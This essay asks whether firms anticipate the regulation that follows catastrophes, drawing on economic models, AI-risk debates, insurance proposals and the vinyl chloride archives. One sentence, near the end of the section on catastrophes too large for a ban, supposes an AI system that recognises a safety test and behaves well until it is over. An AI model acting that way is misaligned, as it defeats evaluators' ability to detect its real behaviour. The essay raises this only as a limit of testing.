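# Do firms anticipate the regulation that follows a catastrophe in their own industry?

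## The deterrence claim and what would count as evidence for it

Catastrophe-driven regulation means rules that a government adopts mainly because of a particular disaster. Such rules usually bind a whole industry, not only the firm at fault. For example, around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which brought in rigorous clinical trials and closer oversight for new drugs (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Every company selling new drugs in the country had to comply, including the great majority that had never handled thalidomide.

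New rules are one part of regulatory backlash, a wider political reaction that also includes bans, investigations and the loss of permission to operate. Its harshest form is a post-catastrophe ban, in which a government prohibits an activity, or halts it for a long time, after it has caused a disaster. Some scholars doubt that large reforms happen without a crisis. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a study of how the world might govern artificial intelligence, major change in global institutions "requires crisis", as the First World War was needed to create the League of Nations and the Second to create the United Nations. The study acknowledges that climate change is a difficult case for this view, because a slow crisis and a fairly clear scientific consensus have still produced little action.

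If governments often respond to disasters with bans or harsh rules, firms may anticipate this. The deterrence claim is that they do, and that they therefore take precautions beforehand to protect their own future. Such a change of conduct, made before any disaster or rule because the firm expects one, is an anticipatory adjustment. If the claim is true, the prospect of a ban partly substitutes for a regulator before one exists.

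Economists who study product safety take this idea seriously. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) listed the reasons a company has to make safe products: customers pay more for them, accidents damage its name, victims sue, and unsafe products "could result in burdensome regulation of the industry". A company that looks far enough ahead should therefore care about safety out of self-interest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, went on to explain why they thought these incentives might be too weak in AI development.

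### The argument about AI disasters

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), by a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, predicts "a near shutdown of AI research" if politicians and the press can blame a large technology company for millions of deaths. lc was answering the argument that governments would do little after an AI disaster because they did little to prevent the next pandemic after Covid killed millions. lc thought a nuclear accident was a better comparison, because people see a pandemic as a natural event but can blame a reactor accident on the reactor's owner. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not conclusively kill anyone, yet in lc's account the rules that followed made new American reactors hopelessly uneconomic. lc argued that an AI disaster would also give politicians and the press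 someone to blame, and that many of them already disliked the technology companies.

Those who replied were less sure. Rob Bensinger objected that the title was too confident. He thought a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI incident that might move governments to act, could either lengthen or shorten the time before very powerful systems arrive. A commenter, Bucky, pointed out that a country could deal with its own reactors alone, and that rules which merely hold back growth pass more easily than measures that cost public money. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but a small one not to, and thought small ones were more likely. Others asked what a government would ban, since chips are sold everywhere, code is easy to copy, and a banned lab could change its name or move to another country. Another commenter, lc, granted that a ban modelled on one accident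 might only delay things a little.

Donald Hobson's objection seems to me-too easily overlooked.

 

He imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI, while others blame hackers, terrorists or poor security. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but the public is unsure and the news has moved on. Covid gives this worry some support. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak began the pandemic. It adds that gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, continued largely unfettered around the world in August 2025. Backlash probably requires agreement about who or what was to blame, as well as many deaths.

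lc's post is a forecast about governments. It contains no claim that AI laboratories were already behaving better because they shared the forecast, and deterrence depends on exactly that. A laboratory whose managers believe lc has a reason to be careful even if lc is wrong, and one whose managers expect a muddle has little reason even if lc is right. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, carried a similar warning in 2025: one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and bring a wave of restrictive rules. That article called for more government expertise, on the ground that private companies acting alone would probably not manage the risks. One can evidently believe in the backlash without trusting it to restrain anyone.

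### Five links

For a feared ban to make a firm safer, five things have to be true:

1. The firm sees that its work could cause a catastrophe.
2. It expects harsh rules to follow.
3. It expects those rules to hit its own profits.
4. That expected loss outweighs the gain from going ahead.
5. It responds with care, and not with lobbying, concealment or haste.

A firm that is sure its product is safe has no reason to fear the aftermath of an accident. Askell and her co-authors thought this was a real danger in AI, because even specialists find it hard to predict how a neural network will fail, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions.

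Regulation is also hard to predict. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (September 2026) reported that the United States had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Yet that June the Commerce Department had forced the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. An executive could conclude either that the government will leave AI companies largely unregulated or that it will intervene directly.

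Not everyone who foresees regulation dreads it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described a conversation with the unnamed head of a leading AI company. In the version in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive expected governments to step in only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regarded that as the best case. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the executive had made the forecast that the deterrence claim requires and saw the rules as a rescue.

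As a hypothetical example, suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, a ban would cost the firm $10 billion, and its managers see a 50 percent chance of a ban after a catastrophe. The precaution then saves the firm an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If it costs $80 million a year in delay, a firm that counts only this benefit will skip it. If managers were certain that a ban would follow a catastrophe, they would value the precaution at $100 million a year and adopt it.

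Several things reduce the figure further. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so it is partly judgment-proof, a problem that a Lawfare contributor sees in AI companies. The public tends to judge a whole industry by its worst member, so a careful firm may suffer the ban anyway, and each firm is tempted to free-ride on the caution of the rest. Rivals also make it harder for a firm to slow down. Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop but cannot do so alone because, as Fortune (2026) reported, competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

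Even a firm that fears a ban may not act with care. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because they feared that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They responded by calling for more research, which did not make cigarettes safer.

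The threat of a catastrophe might also make firms move faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first. A warning shot that makes both more afraid of disaster therefore barely slows them, and it speeds them up if each thinks itself the safer of the two, since each then has more reason to move before its rival. The result assumes that the harm is symmetrical, though the model also allows for liability that falls on the developer at fault. An industry-wide ban, however, would be a similarly symmetrical loss.

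### Foreseeing, acting and lowering the danger

Foreseeing a backlash, acting on the forecast, and acting in a way that lowers the danger are three different things, though people who discuss these cases often conflate them. Suppose a man lets his dog run loose in a park, knowing that if any dog bites a child, the council will ban all dogs from the grass. If he tells the other owners this but changes nothing, he has foreseen the backlash without acting on it. If he signs a petition against a ban, or starts coming at dawn when no one will see, he has acted on his forecast, but the dog is as likely to bite as before. He makes children safer only if he puts the dog on a lead near the playground.

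Company records need to be sorted in the same way. A memo that warns of "another Three Mile Island" is evidence of foresight, and a larger lobbying budget is evidence of action, but evidence of lower danger has to come from the plant or the product itself, such as smaller stocks of a poisonous chemical, a postponed launch, or a project that managers stopped because of a test result.

### Two traps in the record

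Historians know most about industries that had disasters, because an explosion or a bank failure leads to an inquiry with the power to open firms' internal files. When fear of a ban prevents a disaster, there is no inquiry and the files stay closed.

Looking only at disasters can make deterrence seem much weaker than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 firms take care because they fear a ban, and each runs a 1 percent chance of disaster, while the other 10 ignore the threat and each run a 20 percent chance. On average, the careful firms will have 0.9 disasters and the careless ones 2. Investigators would trace about two in three disasters to carelessness and might conclude that fear of regulation seldom works, even though it worked on nine firms in ten. It is just as easy to credit that fear for an industry's lack of disasters, which may instead be due to luck, existing law or a technology that was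 never very dangerous.

Near misses, events that could have become disasters and did not, provide a little evidence even without a catastrophe, but only where firms record and share them.

Hindsight causes a different error. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some students were told that one of the endings had happened, and others were told nothing about the outcome. Among English-speaking students, the average probability given to a British victory was 34 percent without an ending and 57 percent after reading that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across several stories, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than people who had not, by about 11 percentage points on average. The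 effect was strongest for endings that had seemed least likely beforehand, as most catastrophes do.

The students who believed the British had won also thought it highly relevant that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they largely failed to do so. An inquiry that finds one worried memo among thousands also knows the ending, and may overrate the memo's relevance for the same reason.

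Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but an easy precaution against it is to ask what else the managers were reading that week and how many equally alarming memos were not followed by an accident.

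The surviving cases are mostly failures, and hindsight makes the people in them look better informed than they were. Together, these two biases make it easier to conclude that managers knew and went ahead regardless, which is sometimes true.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show under what conditions a calculating firm would take care, but not whether real managers calculate that way. Company papers, court exhibits and inquiry reports are the closest evidence of what managers expected at the time, in their own words, though they mostly cover firms that ended in trouble. The record of what governments did after disasters can show whether a fear of harsh rules would have been accurate, but not whether anyone had that fear.

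Statistical studies can avoid part of the selection problem by covering many firms, including those that never had a disaster. But because catastrophes are rare, these studies have to rely on more common events such as spills, injuries and fines. An event study measures how share prices moved relative to the general market when news broke, which can show whether investors expected one firm's disaster to cost its rivals money. Investors form that expectation after the disaster, whereas the deterrence claim is about what managers believed before it.

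Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually involve small stakes and often use students in place of executives. Surveys reach real managers but record only what those managers are willing to tell a researcher. Statements by the heads of AI companies are the most direct evidence on the present case, though the speakers have a strong interest in what governments do next.

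## Economic models of a firm facing a possible ban

The sum that set an $80 million precaution against a $10 billion ban follows a general rule. For a firm that takes care only because it fears a ban, a precaution pays if

c < d × b × V

where c is the cost of the precaution, d is the cut it makes in the chance of a catastrophe, b is the chance that a ban follows a catastrophe, and V is the future profit that the ban would destroy, valued in today's money.

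One firm's interest in preventing a catastrophe falls short of everyone else's. In an invented example with larger figures, a precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The managers put the chance of a ban after a catastrophe at 40 percent, and a ban would cost the firm $500 billion. The precaution therefore saves the firm an expected $1 billion (0.005 × 0.4 × $500 billion), and the firm will buy it if it costs less than that.

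If the industry has six equal firms and the ban would close them all, the precaution is worth $6 billion to the six together, but the firm that has to pay for it counts only its own $1 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion, no firm buys it, although it is worth twice that to the industry. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the same precaution is worth $50 billion to society, fifty times what one firm will pay. A government cannot close that gap by making the ban more likely, because even if the ban were certain, the precaution would be worth only $2.5 billion to one firm and $15 billion to all six.

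The formula also depends on what managers believe, which may be wrong. If they put the firm's total risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, the firm will never pay more than $200 million for a precaution, because they believe no precaution can reduce the risk by more than that. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects AI developers to be overoptimistic in this way. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, thinks the race to build powerful AI favours whoever most underestimates the danger, just as an auction often goes to whoever most overestimates the prize.

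### Restraint that keeps a rule away

So far b has been fixed, but firms can try to change it by voluntarily restraining themselves so that government rules become unnecessary or milder. Economists call this pre-emptive self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled it for a polluting industry in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2000.

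The firms first choose how much pollution to cut, and they cannot reverse that choice. Consumers then see how clean the industry is and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort, because consumers have to inform themselves, find one another and agree on what to ask for. If they go ahead, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms make and sell their goods under whatever rules then apply. The firms can foresee all this, so they start by looking for the cheapest cut in pollution that will keep consumers from campaigning.

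Restraint works because it lowers what consumers would gain by organising. The first cuts in pollution matter most to them, so once firms have made those cuts, a law would add less. If a law would be worth $100 to a consumer and campaigning for it would cost $30, the consumer gains nothing by campaigning when the industry already provides $70 of the benefit. The industry cuts pollution less than a law would require, and consumers save the cost of a campaign. Under conditions that Maxwell and colleagues spell out, both sides end up better off than if they had fought over a law.

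How far firms restrain themselves depends on what it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers will never campaign and the firms do nothing. As it falls, the firms have to offer more. If it falls far enough, they may have to offer nearly everything a law would require, and may then drop their restraint and fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that governments should be wary of subsidising consumer campaigns, because the subsidies could end the restraint they were meant to encourage.

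This result supports the deterrence claim in quiet times, and the three economists also found lower toxic emissions in American states with more members of conservation groups. It gives less support after a disaster, when the press publicises the danger, victims find one another, and politicians look for proposals, which leaves campaigners with much less to do. These conditions are close to the case in the model where organising costs almost nothing and a firm's restraint no longer prevents regulation. The model also assumes that everyone can see a firm's restraint. Consumers can read a company's safety pledge but cannot easily judge its testing, so a firm that wants to keep regulators away has reason to spend on the pledge.

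### Does a stronger threat produce more care?

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that a firm might not anticipate regulation, although most economists had assumed that it does. Their simpler model has one industry, one environmental group and a regulator. If the group pays for a campaign, the regulator proposes a rule, which then passes or fails by chance. The group will campaign only if the chance that the rule passes, multiplied by what the group still has to gain, exceeds the cost of the campaign.

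The table gives an invented example of the model. Full compliance would cost the industry $100 million, and the cost rises with the square of the amount cleaned up. A campaign costs the group a tenth of what the full rule would be worth to it.

| Chance that the rule passes | Restraint needed to stop a campaign, as a share of the full rule | Cost of that restraint | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
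|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | $11 million | $15 million | Restraint |
| 50% | 80% | $64 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| 90% | 89% | $79 million | $90 million | Restraint |

When the rule is unlikely, a little voluntary restraint is enough to discourage the group, so the industry provides it. When the rule is nearly certain, the industry would have to clean up anyway, so it may as well do so voluntarily and avoid the fight. At intermediate probabilities, discouraging the group is already expensive and the rule might fail anyway, so the industry does not restrain itself. Raising the probability of the rule from 15 to 50 percent makes this industry give up its voluntary restraint, though half the time the rule will then force it to clean up in full.

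Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost the group. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this by spreading out the possible costs while keeping their average the same, on a scale where the full rule was worth 0.5 to the group. When the average campaign cost was 0.17, greater uncertainty raised the industry's restraint from 0.32 to 0.37, because firms did a little extra in case the group could campaign cheaply. When the average was 0.05, greater uncertainty lowered restraint from 0.45 to 0.39. A group with low costs could now campaign for nothing, and only full compliance would have stopped it, so the industry did only enough to deter a group with high costs.

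These odd results arise when firms are trying to prevent a rule. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, restraint has value only if it prevents the campaign altogether. A precaution against a catastrophe has value even if it only lowers the odds of one, and in the formula above a higher b always makes it more valuable. A firm trying to prevent the disaster itself therefore has a more straightforward reason to respond to a stronger threat.

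### Shared reputation and free-riding

An industry-wide ban punishes firms for what their rivals do. The management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett call this a "reputation commons" problem, by analogy with a common pasture that every herder has a reason to overgraze. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that firms share such a commons whenever one firm's act can harm the others. According to *Banks' Reputation Commons*, all the organisations in an industry may face sanctions when one of them badly violates what the public expects. Firms share a reputation partly because, as Trout notes, customers can see an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of a particular product.

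A good shared reputation benefits careless firms too, so each firm would like the others to do the work of maintaining it. This free-riding appears in Maxwell and colleagues' model when firms don't coordinate. Each would rather skip its own clean-up and benefit from the milder law that the others' efforts bring about. A firm will still do a modest share if its contribution is what keeps consumers from campaigning. Because of this free-riding, Maxwell and colleagues would let competitors agree on pollution cuts, although antitrust law usually restricts agreements among rivals.

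Besides free-riding, a firm may take less care because it expects a rival to cause a ban. Suppose the firm in the first example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of its rivals will bring on a ban, whatever it does itself. Half the time, its own precaution would protect profits that a rival's accident destroys anyway, so the value of that precaution falls from $1 billion to $500 million. A firm that is certain a rival will cause a ban has no reason to take care at all. If the government closed only the firm at fault, precaution would regain its full value, since a careful firm would keep its business and probably gain the culprit's customers.

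Firms do sometimes cooperate. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examined why firms join their trade association's programmes, using ten years of data from the chemical industry. The evidence suggested that they joined to keep a generally useful institution alive rather than for benefits reserved for members. But cooperation may come late. Trout points out that from 1975 American law obliged nuclear operators to cover part of one another's losses from a major accident. Although they knew that one operator's accident would cost them all, they formed their mutual insurer and an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island.

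Trout adds that good intentions would not fully solve the problem. If several developers each honestly judge whether a system is safe to release, the most mistaken one determines whether it is released, and that developer's judgment is likely to be worse when there are more developers.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and companies behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who faces a bill for $100,000 will treat it like a bill for $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. It is too willing to build the plant, and spends too little on safety once the plant is built. In Shavell's model, an injurer that is liable for any accident it causes takes no care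 if its assets are low enough, and takes more care as its assets grow.

A ban is a partial remedy because it threatens future profits, which victims might struggle to collect. But if lawsuits after a $10 trillion catastrophe would wipe out the firm in the first example, its owners would lose their $500 billion anyway, and a ban would take nothing more from them. V should therefore include only the losses a ban would add to those from the catastrophe's other consequences. A ban adds the most to the owners' losses when the courts would not have held the firm liable, or when a rival caused the accident.

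Some firms escape paying because nobody can show that they caused the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this case from insolvency, though earlier writers had tended to treat the two as the same problem. In the formula, a firm with too little to lose has a low V, and a firm that expects to escape blame has a low b. Requiring firms to hold more money would help only when the problem is a low V.

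Shavell also compared two legal rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was, so care only lowers its chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took proper care. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, and a firm may do so even when its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. An industry-wide ban resembles an extreme form of strict liability, since a firm can lose everything without having had an accident. A government could copy the advantage of the negligence rule by promising to spare firms with good safety practices, but it would have to be able to identify those firms and keep its promise while the public was still grieving.

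Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover. The technology giants could, but many start-ups probably could not. Such estimates go out of date quickly because the start-ups are growing so fast. Even a company that could pay $20 billion would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, after a $10 trillion catastrophe.

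Trout doubts that this cap on losses is the industry's main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident. Competition for the market and overconfidence seem to matter more.

One remedy in Shavell's paper is compulsory insurance, which replaces a remote chance of ruin with a regular premium. An insurer that can observe how careful the firm is can charge less for more care, which gives the firm a reason to take it. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care. For the largest risks, the savings are modest. On a $20 billion policy, cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point would save about $100 million a year in premiums. Trout therefore places less hope in premiums than in a specialised insurer, which might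 set minimum safety standards for all the leading developers and pay for research that no single developer wants to fund. Trout would make such insurance compulsory, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one.

### When the threat backfires

A firm that expects a ban may rush its product to market. Suppose a new product will earn $20 billion a year for five years, whenever it goes on sale. Delaying the launch by a year for testing postpones those earnings, which costs the firm about $5 billion at an interest rate of 5 percent. Now suppose the managers expect a ban in five years whatever they do, because they think a rival is bound to cause a disaster. The same delay then costs a full year of earnings, or $20 billion. The expected ban quadruples the cost of testing without making the tests more useful.

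A firm rushes its product to market only if it believes that its own conduct does not affect the date of the ban. A firm whose product is the most likely cause of the disaster would bring the ban closer by rushing. Lawmakers can make firms rush more by exempting products already on sale, which gives every firm a reason to launch before the ban. Managers may also hope that a product with a hundred million users will be harder to ban than one still in the laboratory.

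Competition has a similar effect. If a safety delay raises the chance of losing a $500 billion market to a rival by one percentage point, its expected cost to the firm is $5 billion, five times what the precaution in the first example was worth. Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups, falling behind is the most vivid threat to survival, and a rare disaster seems remote by comparison.

A firm can also spend the money on lobbying. The firm in the first example faces an expected loss from a ban of 0.02 × 0.4 × $500 billion, or $4 billion. The precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter and saves $1 billion. A lobbying campaign that lowers b from 0.4 to 0.3 also saves $1 billion, but does not make a catastrophe less likely. The campaign also lowers the value of the precaution to $750 million, so a firm that would have bought it for $900 million no longer will.

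In Maxwell and colleagues' model, restraint and lobbying go together. A firm that has already made the cheap improvements would find further ones expensive, so if a campaign for regulation starts, it has more reason to lobby against having to make them. A company that publishes many safety commitments and also opposes safety bills may be a hypocrite, but it may equally be doing what the model predicts of any profit-seeking firm.

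A firm can also expect the rules to apply to another company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts its system for users such as hospitals or law firms. If a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone, no higher than the level the two would have reached without any rule, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been without the rule. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and raise both their profits, because each can count on the other to do its share.

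Laufer and colleagues analysed rules already in force. Still, if a developer expected a government to respond to an AI disaster by regulating hospitals and banks, it would have little reason to fear the response.

### Catastrophes too large for a ban

The chance of a ban, b, probably rises with the size of the disaster, but only up to a point. A small accident may lead to an inquiry and a fine, while a disaster that kills a million people could well lead to a ban. After a catastrophe that destroyed the government, or one caused by AI systems that nobody could switch off, there might be no one able to impose a ban and no industry left to ban. In that case b is zero, so d × b × V is also zero, however much the precaution would reduce the risk. V may be zero too, because the catastrophe would already have destroyed the profits. Fear of a ban then gives a firm no reason to prevent the worst outcomes,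 where a precaution is worth most to everyone else.

Managers presumably want to survive, whether or not they expect a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of that motive on two rival states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state runs a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, each prefers to pause even if the other races, so they need no treaty. When the states are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe, both race, even if they think the race will probably end in ruin.

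Roussel and colleagues found two other situations between these extremes. In one, both states would pause if they trusted each other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing attractive in more cases.

If companies reason in the same way, developers' fear for their own lives might restrain them even where fear of a ban could not. But this restraint is unreliable, and weakest when rivals are close. A manager who holds back is also still exposed to the risks others take, just as a cautious firm is still exposed to an industry-wide ban.

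Trout offers a more hopeful argument. No commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but measures against smaller catastrophes should also help prevent the worst ones, to the extent that the two are linked. Fear of a ban might work in the same way, since a developer trying to avoid a disaster that would close its business might unintentionally prevent a much larger one. This would depend on the precaution. Better protection against the theft of an AI model would probably help prevent both, but a test that catches ordinary malfunctions might do little against a system that could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

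## Company and inquiry records: the chemical industry

Chemical companies make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation, from vinyl chloride gas. Until the mid-1970s they also sold the gas as a propellant for some hairsprays and other aerosols. Vinyl chloride can cause angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that only 20 to 30 Americans a year developed. The producers learned of liver tumours in exposed laboratory animals more than a year before American regulators did, and their letters and minutes from that time show what they expected the government to do.

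These papers became public through a lawsuit. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, a Louisiana lawyer, Billy Baggett, sued thirty companies and their trade association on behalf of a chemical worker's widow. The defendants sent him hundreds of thousands of documents, apparently expecting the quantity to defeat the case. The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner went to see the papers in 1993 and based two chapters of their book *Deceit and Denial* (2002) on them.

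Vinyl chloride injured people slowly, unlike an explosion, but the public learned of the harm suddenly in January 1974, and strict rules followed within months.

### What the producers knew

For two decades the accepted limit for vinyl chloride in American workplaces was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1959 a Dow Chemical scientist warned B.F. Goodrich, another producer, that this level would cause "rather appreciable injury" to people who breathed it all day. PBS's *The Program*, which accompanied a documentary about the industry's papers, includes the warning among its dated extracts. In 1964 a Goodrich doctor, John Creech, found workers whose finger bones were dissolving. Goodrich told other producers, and at a meeting in October 1966 it asked them to be discreet. The meeting notes say it particularly wanted to avoid exposés like *Silent Spring*, which had turned many people against pesticides,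 and *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car makers that had helped bring about a federal car-safety law a month earlier.

The producers' trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, paid for a study of the bone disease. In 1969 the researchers recommended enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 ppm. *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues published by the European Environment Agency, states that an association committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. The committee wanted the report to call the cause of the disease unknown.

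In 1970 the Italian doctor P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm. Cesare Maltoni, in Bologna, then tested lower doses with partial funding from European producers and found cancers of the liver and kidney at 250 ppm, half the American limit. American companies promised in writing to keep the European results secret and heard them at a meeting in Washington in November 1972. Before the discussion, a manager from the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear the tables of notepaper. By February 1973 a Union Carbide manager had recorded Dow's opinion that the results in rats were "probably undeniable".

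### What they told the government

On 30 January 1973, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that recommends workplace exposure limits, publicly asked for information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. Earlier that month, the Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Agenda Meeting of the MCA Board of Directors* (1973) had listed a proposed research programme on the chemical's "Carcinogenic Potential". The association's vinyl chloride group agreed to describe the research to the press without mentioning cancer, according to the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group that published many of the papers.

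Some managers wanted to tell the government more. A letter to a Conoco executive on 26 March mentioned a "moral obligation" not to withhold significant information and the advantage of speaking first. The association apparently sent the same letter to all the sponsoring companies. By May the association had settled on a narrower policy. Its representatives would not volunteer the European study, but could not deny knowing of it if NIOSH asked.

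*Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects* (1973), an internal Union Carbide memo by R. N. Wheeler, describes that month's planning. Fear of exposure gave the planners a reason to tell the government something. They noted that the March letter "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the companies kept the information from the government. The chairman, T. R. Torkelson of Dow, pressed ICI's David Duffield to get permission to use Maltoni's interim results.

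Five industry representatives met NIOSH on 17 July 1973, and accounts of what they disclosed conflict. Soffritti and colleagues, relying on Markowitz and Rosner, write that nobody mentioned cancer at 250 ppm. Three days after the meeting, however, Best sent member companies the association's confidential notes (*Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, 1973). According to these notes, a NIOSH scientist asked about the European study, and Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. Duffield had also told the meeting that ICI had examined its employees and found no sign of danger.

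NIOSH probably did hear the figure, because the association's staff wrote the notes for insiders within days of the meeting, before it had become controversial. However, the notes come from only one side, and NIOSH staff later said that their own records did not confirm the figure.

The notes do not mention the liver, however. Key (1974), then the director of NIOSH, told the Senate in *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974* that the agency had heard of the European studies but not that they had produced liver cancers. The Environmental Working Group quotes him as saying that the agency would have taken "an entirely different course of action" had it known. The type of tumour mattered because angiosarcoma is so rare that even a few cases among plastics workers would have pointed to the chemical.

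### Did fear of regulation drive the secrecy?

Two Union Carbide memos suggest that managers expected a strict rule and changed what they told the regulator, at least in part to make such a rule less likely. According to Wheeler, the draft presentation to NIOSH had recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The planners removed it because the government tended to cut such limits tenfold, and Union Carbide argued that no resin plant could operate at 5 ppm. They planned to offer 200 ppm instead. Two days after the July meeting, a second memo reported that the chances of "precipitous action by NIOSH" had fallen materially.

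The companies also had other reasons for silence. The results belonged to the European sponsors, and vinyl chloride leaking from packaging into food would have endangered a much larger market. In a July 1975 letter to *Science*, Albert Clark of the trade association defended the secrecy agreement as normal, described the findings as preliminary, and pointed out that a National Cancer Institute scientist had seen them at a conference in Bologna in April 1973. John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, replied that industry should not wait for cancers in people before acting on such ominous results in animals. Clark's letter shows that the findings were less secret than the agreement intended, but it does not explain why the planners dropped the 50 ppm limit.

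Fear of lawsuits had a clearer effect than fear of regulation. A Union Carbide manager noted in February 1973 that workers' compensation laws limited what a producer would owe its own employees, but that a company selling vinyl chloride for aerosols had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". Aerosols were also a small market. By July, Dow and Ethyl had stopped selling vinyl chloride for aerosols, and Union Carbide expected its use in them to end within the year.

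This anticipatory adjustment reduced the danger, and the producers gave up only a small profit to avoid a potentially enormous loss. But they withdrew quietly. Minutes of an association meeting that January record a warning that openly discouraging aerosol use could draw "undue and premature attention" to conditions in the factories. Hairsprays containing the gas remained on sale until the government recalled them in April 1974.

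The producers did much less inside the factories, where the law capped their liability. Dow considered advising its customers to tighten up their operations because it expected a far lower limit. This is the clearest sign in the papers of an expected rule prompting care.

### The dispute over the archive

While Markowitz was an expert witness for a former worker suing chemical companies, the companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton of Rutgers University, to assess *Deceit and Denial*. In a 41-page critique, Scranton accused Markowitz and Rosner of selective quotation and one-sided advocacy. He objected that they wrote of "the industry" when, in his view, there were only individual companies. He also thought it improper that they had suggested reviewers to their publisher and knew who the reviewers were.

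Markowitz and Rosner, writing in History News Network (*The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*), called the critique a diversion filled with inaccuracies and promised to publish it alongside their reply and the documents. They also pointed out that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry. *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz 2009) gives the address of a website with the critique, the reply and thousands of pages of documents. The Nation, which openly sided with them, quoted a vice president of the American Historical Association who found no breach of the association's standards. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*Reducing toxic risks*) called their history "carefully documented".

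Scranton's complaints about the reviewers have no bearing on what the memos contain, but the complaints about quotation and generalisation have some force. Markowitz and Rosner titled their main chapter on vinyl chloride "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", but in Wheeler's memo those words described how a letter might look if the companies stayed silent. The companies also differed. Dow pressed for disclosure, while Union Carbide and Allied Chemical insisted on removing every reference to aerosols from the presentation. These criticisms don't change the evidence of the secrecy agreement or of the decision to drop the 50 ppm limit.

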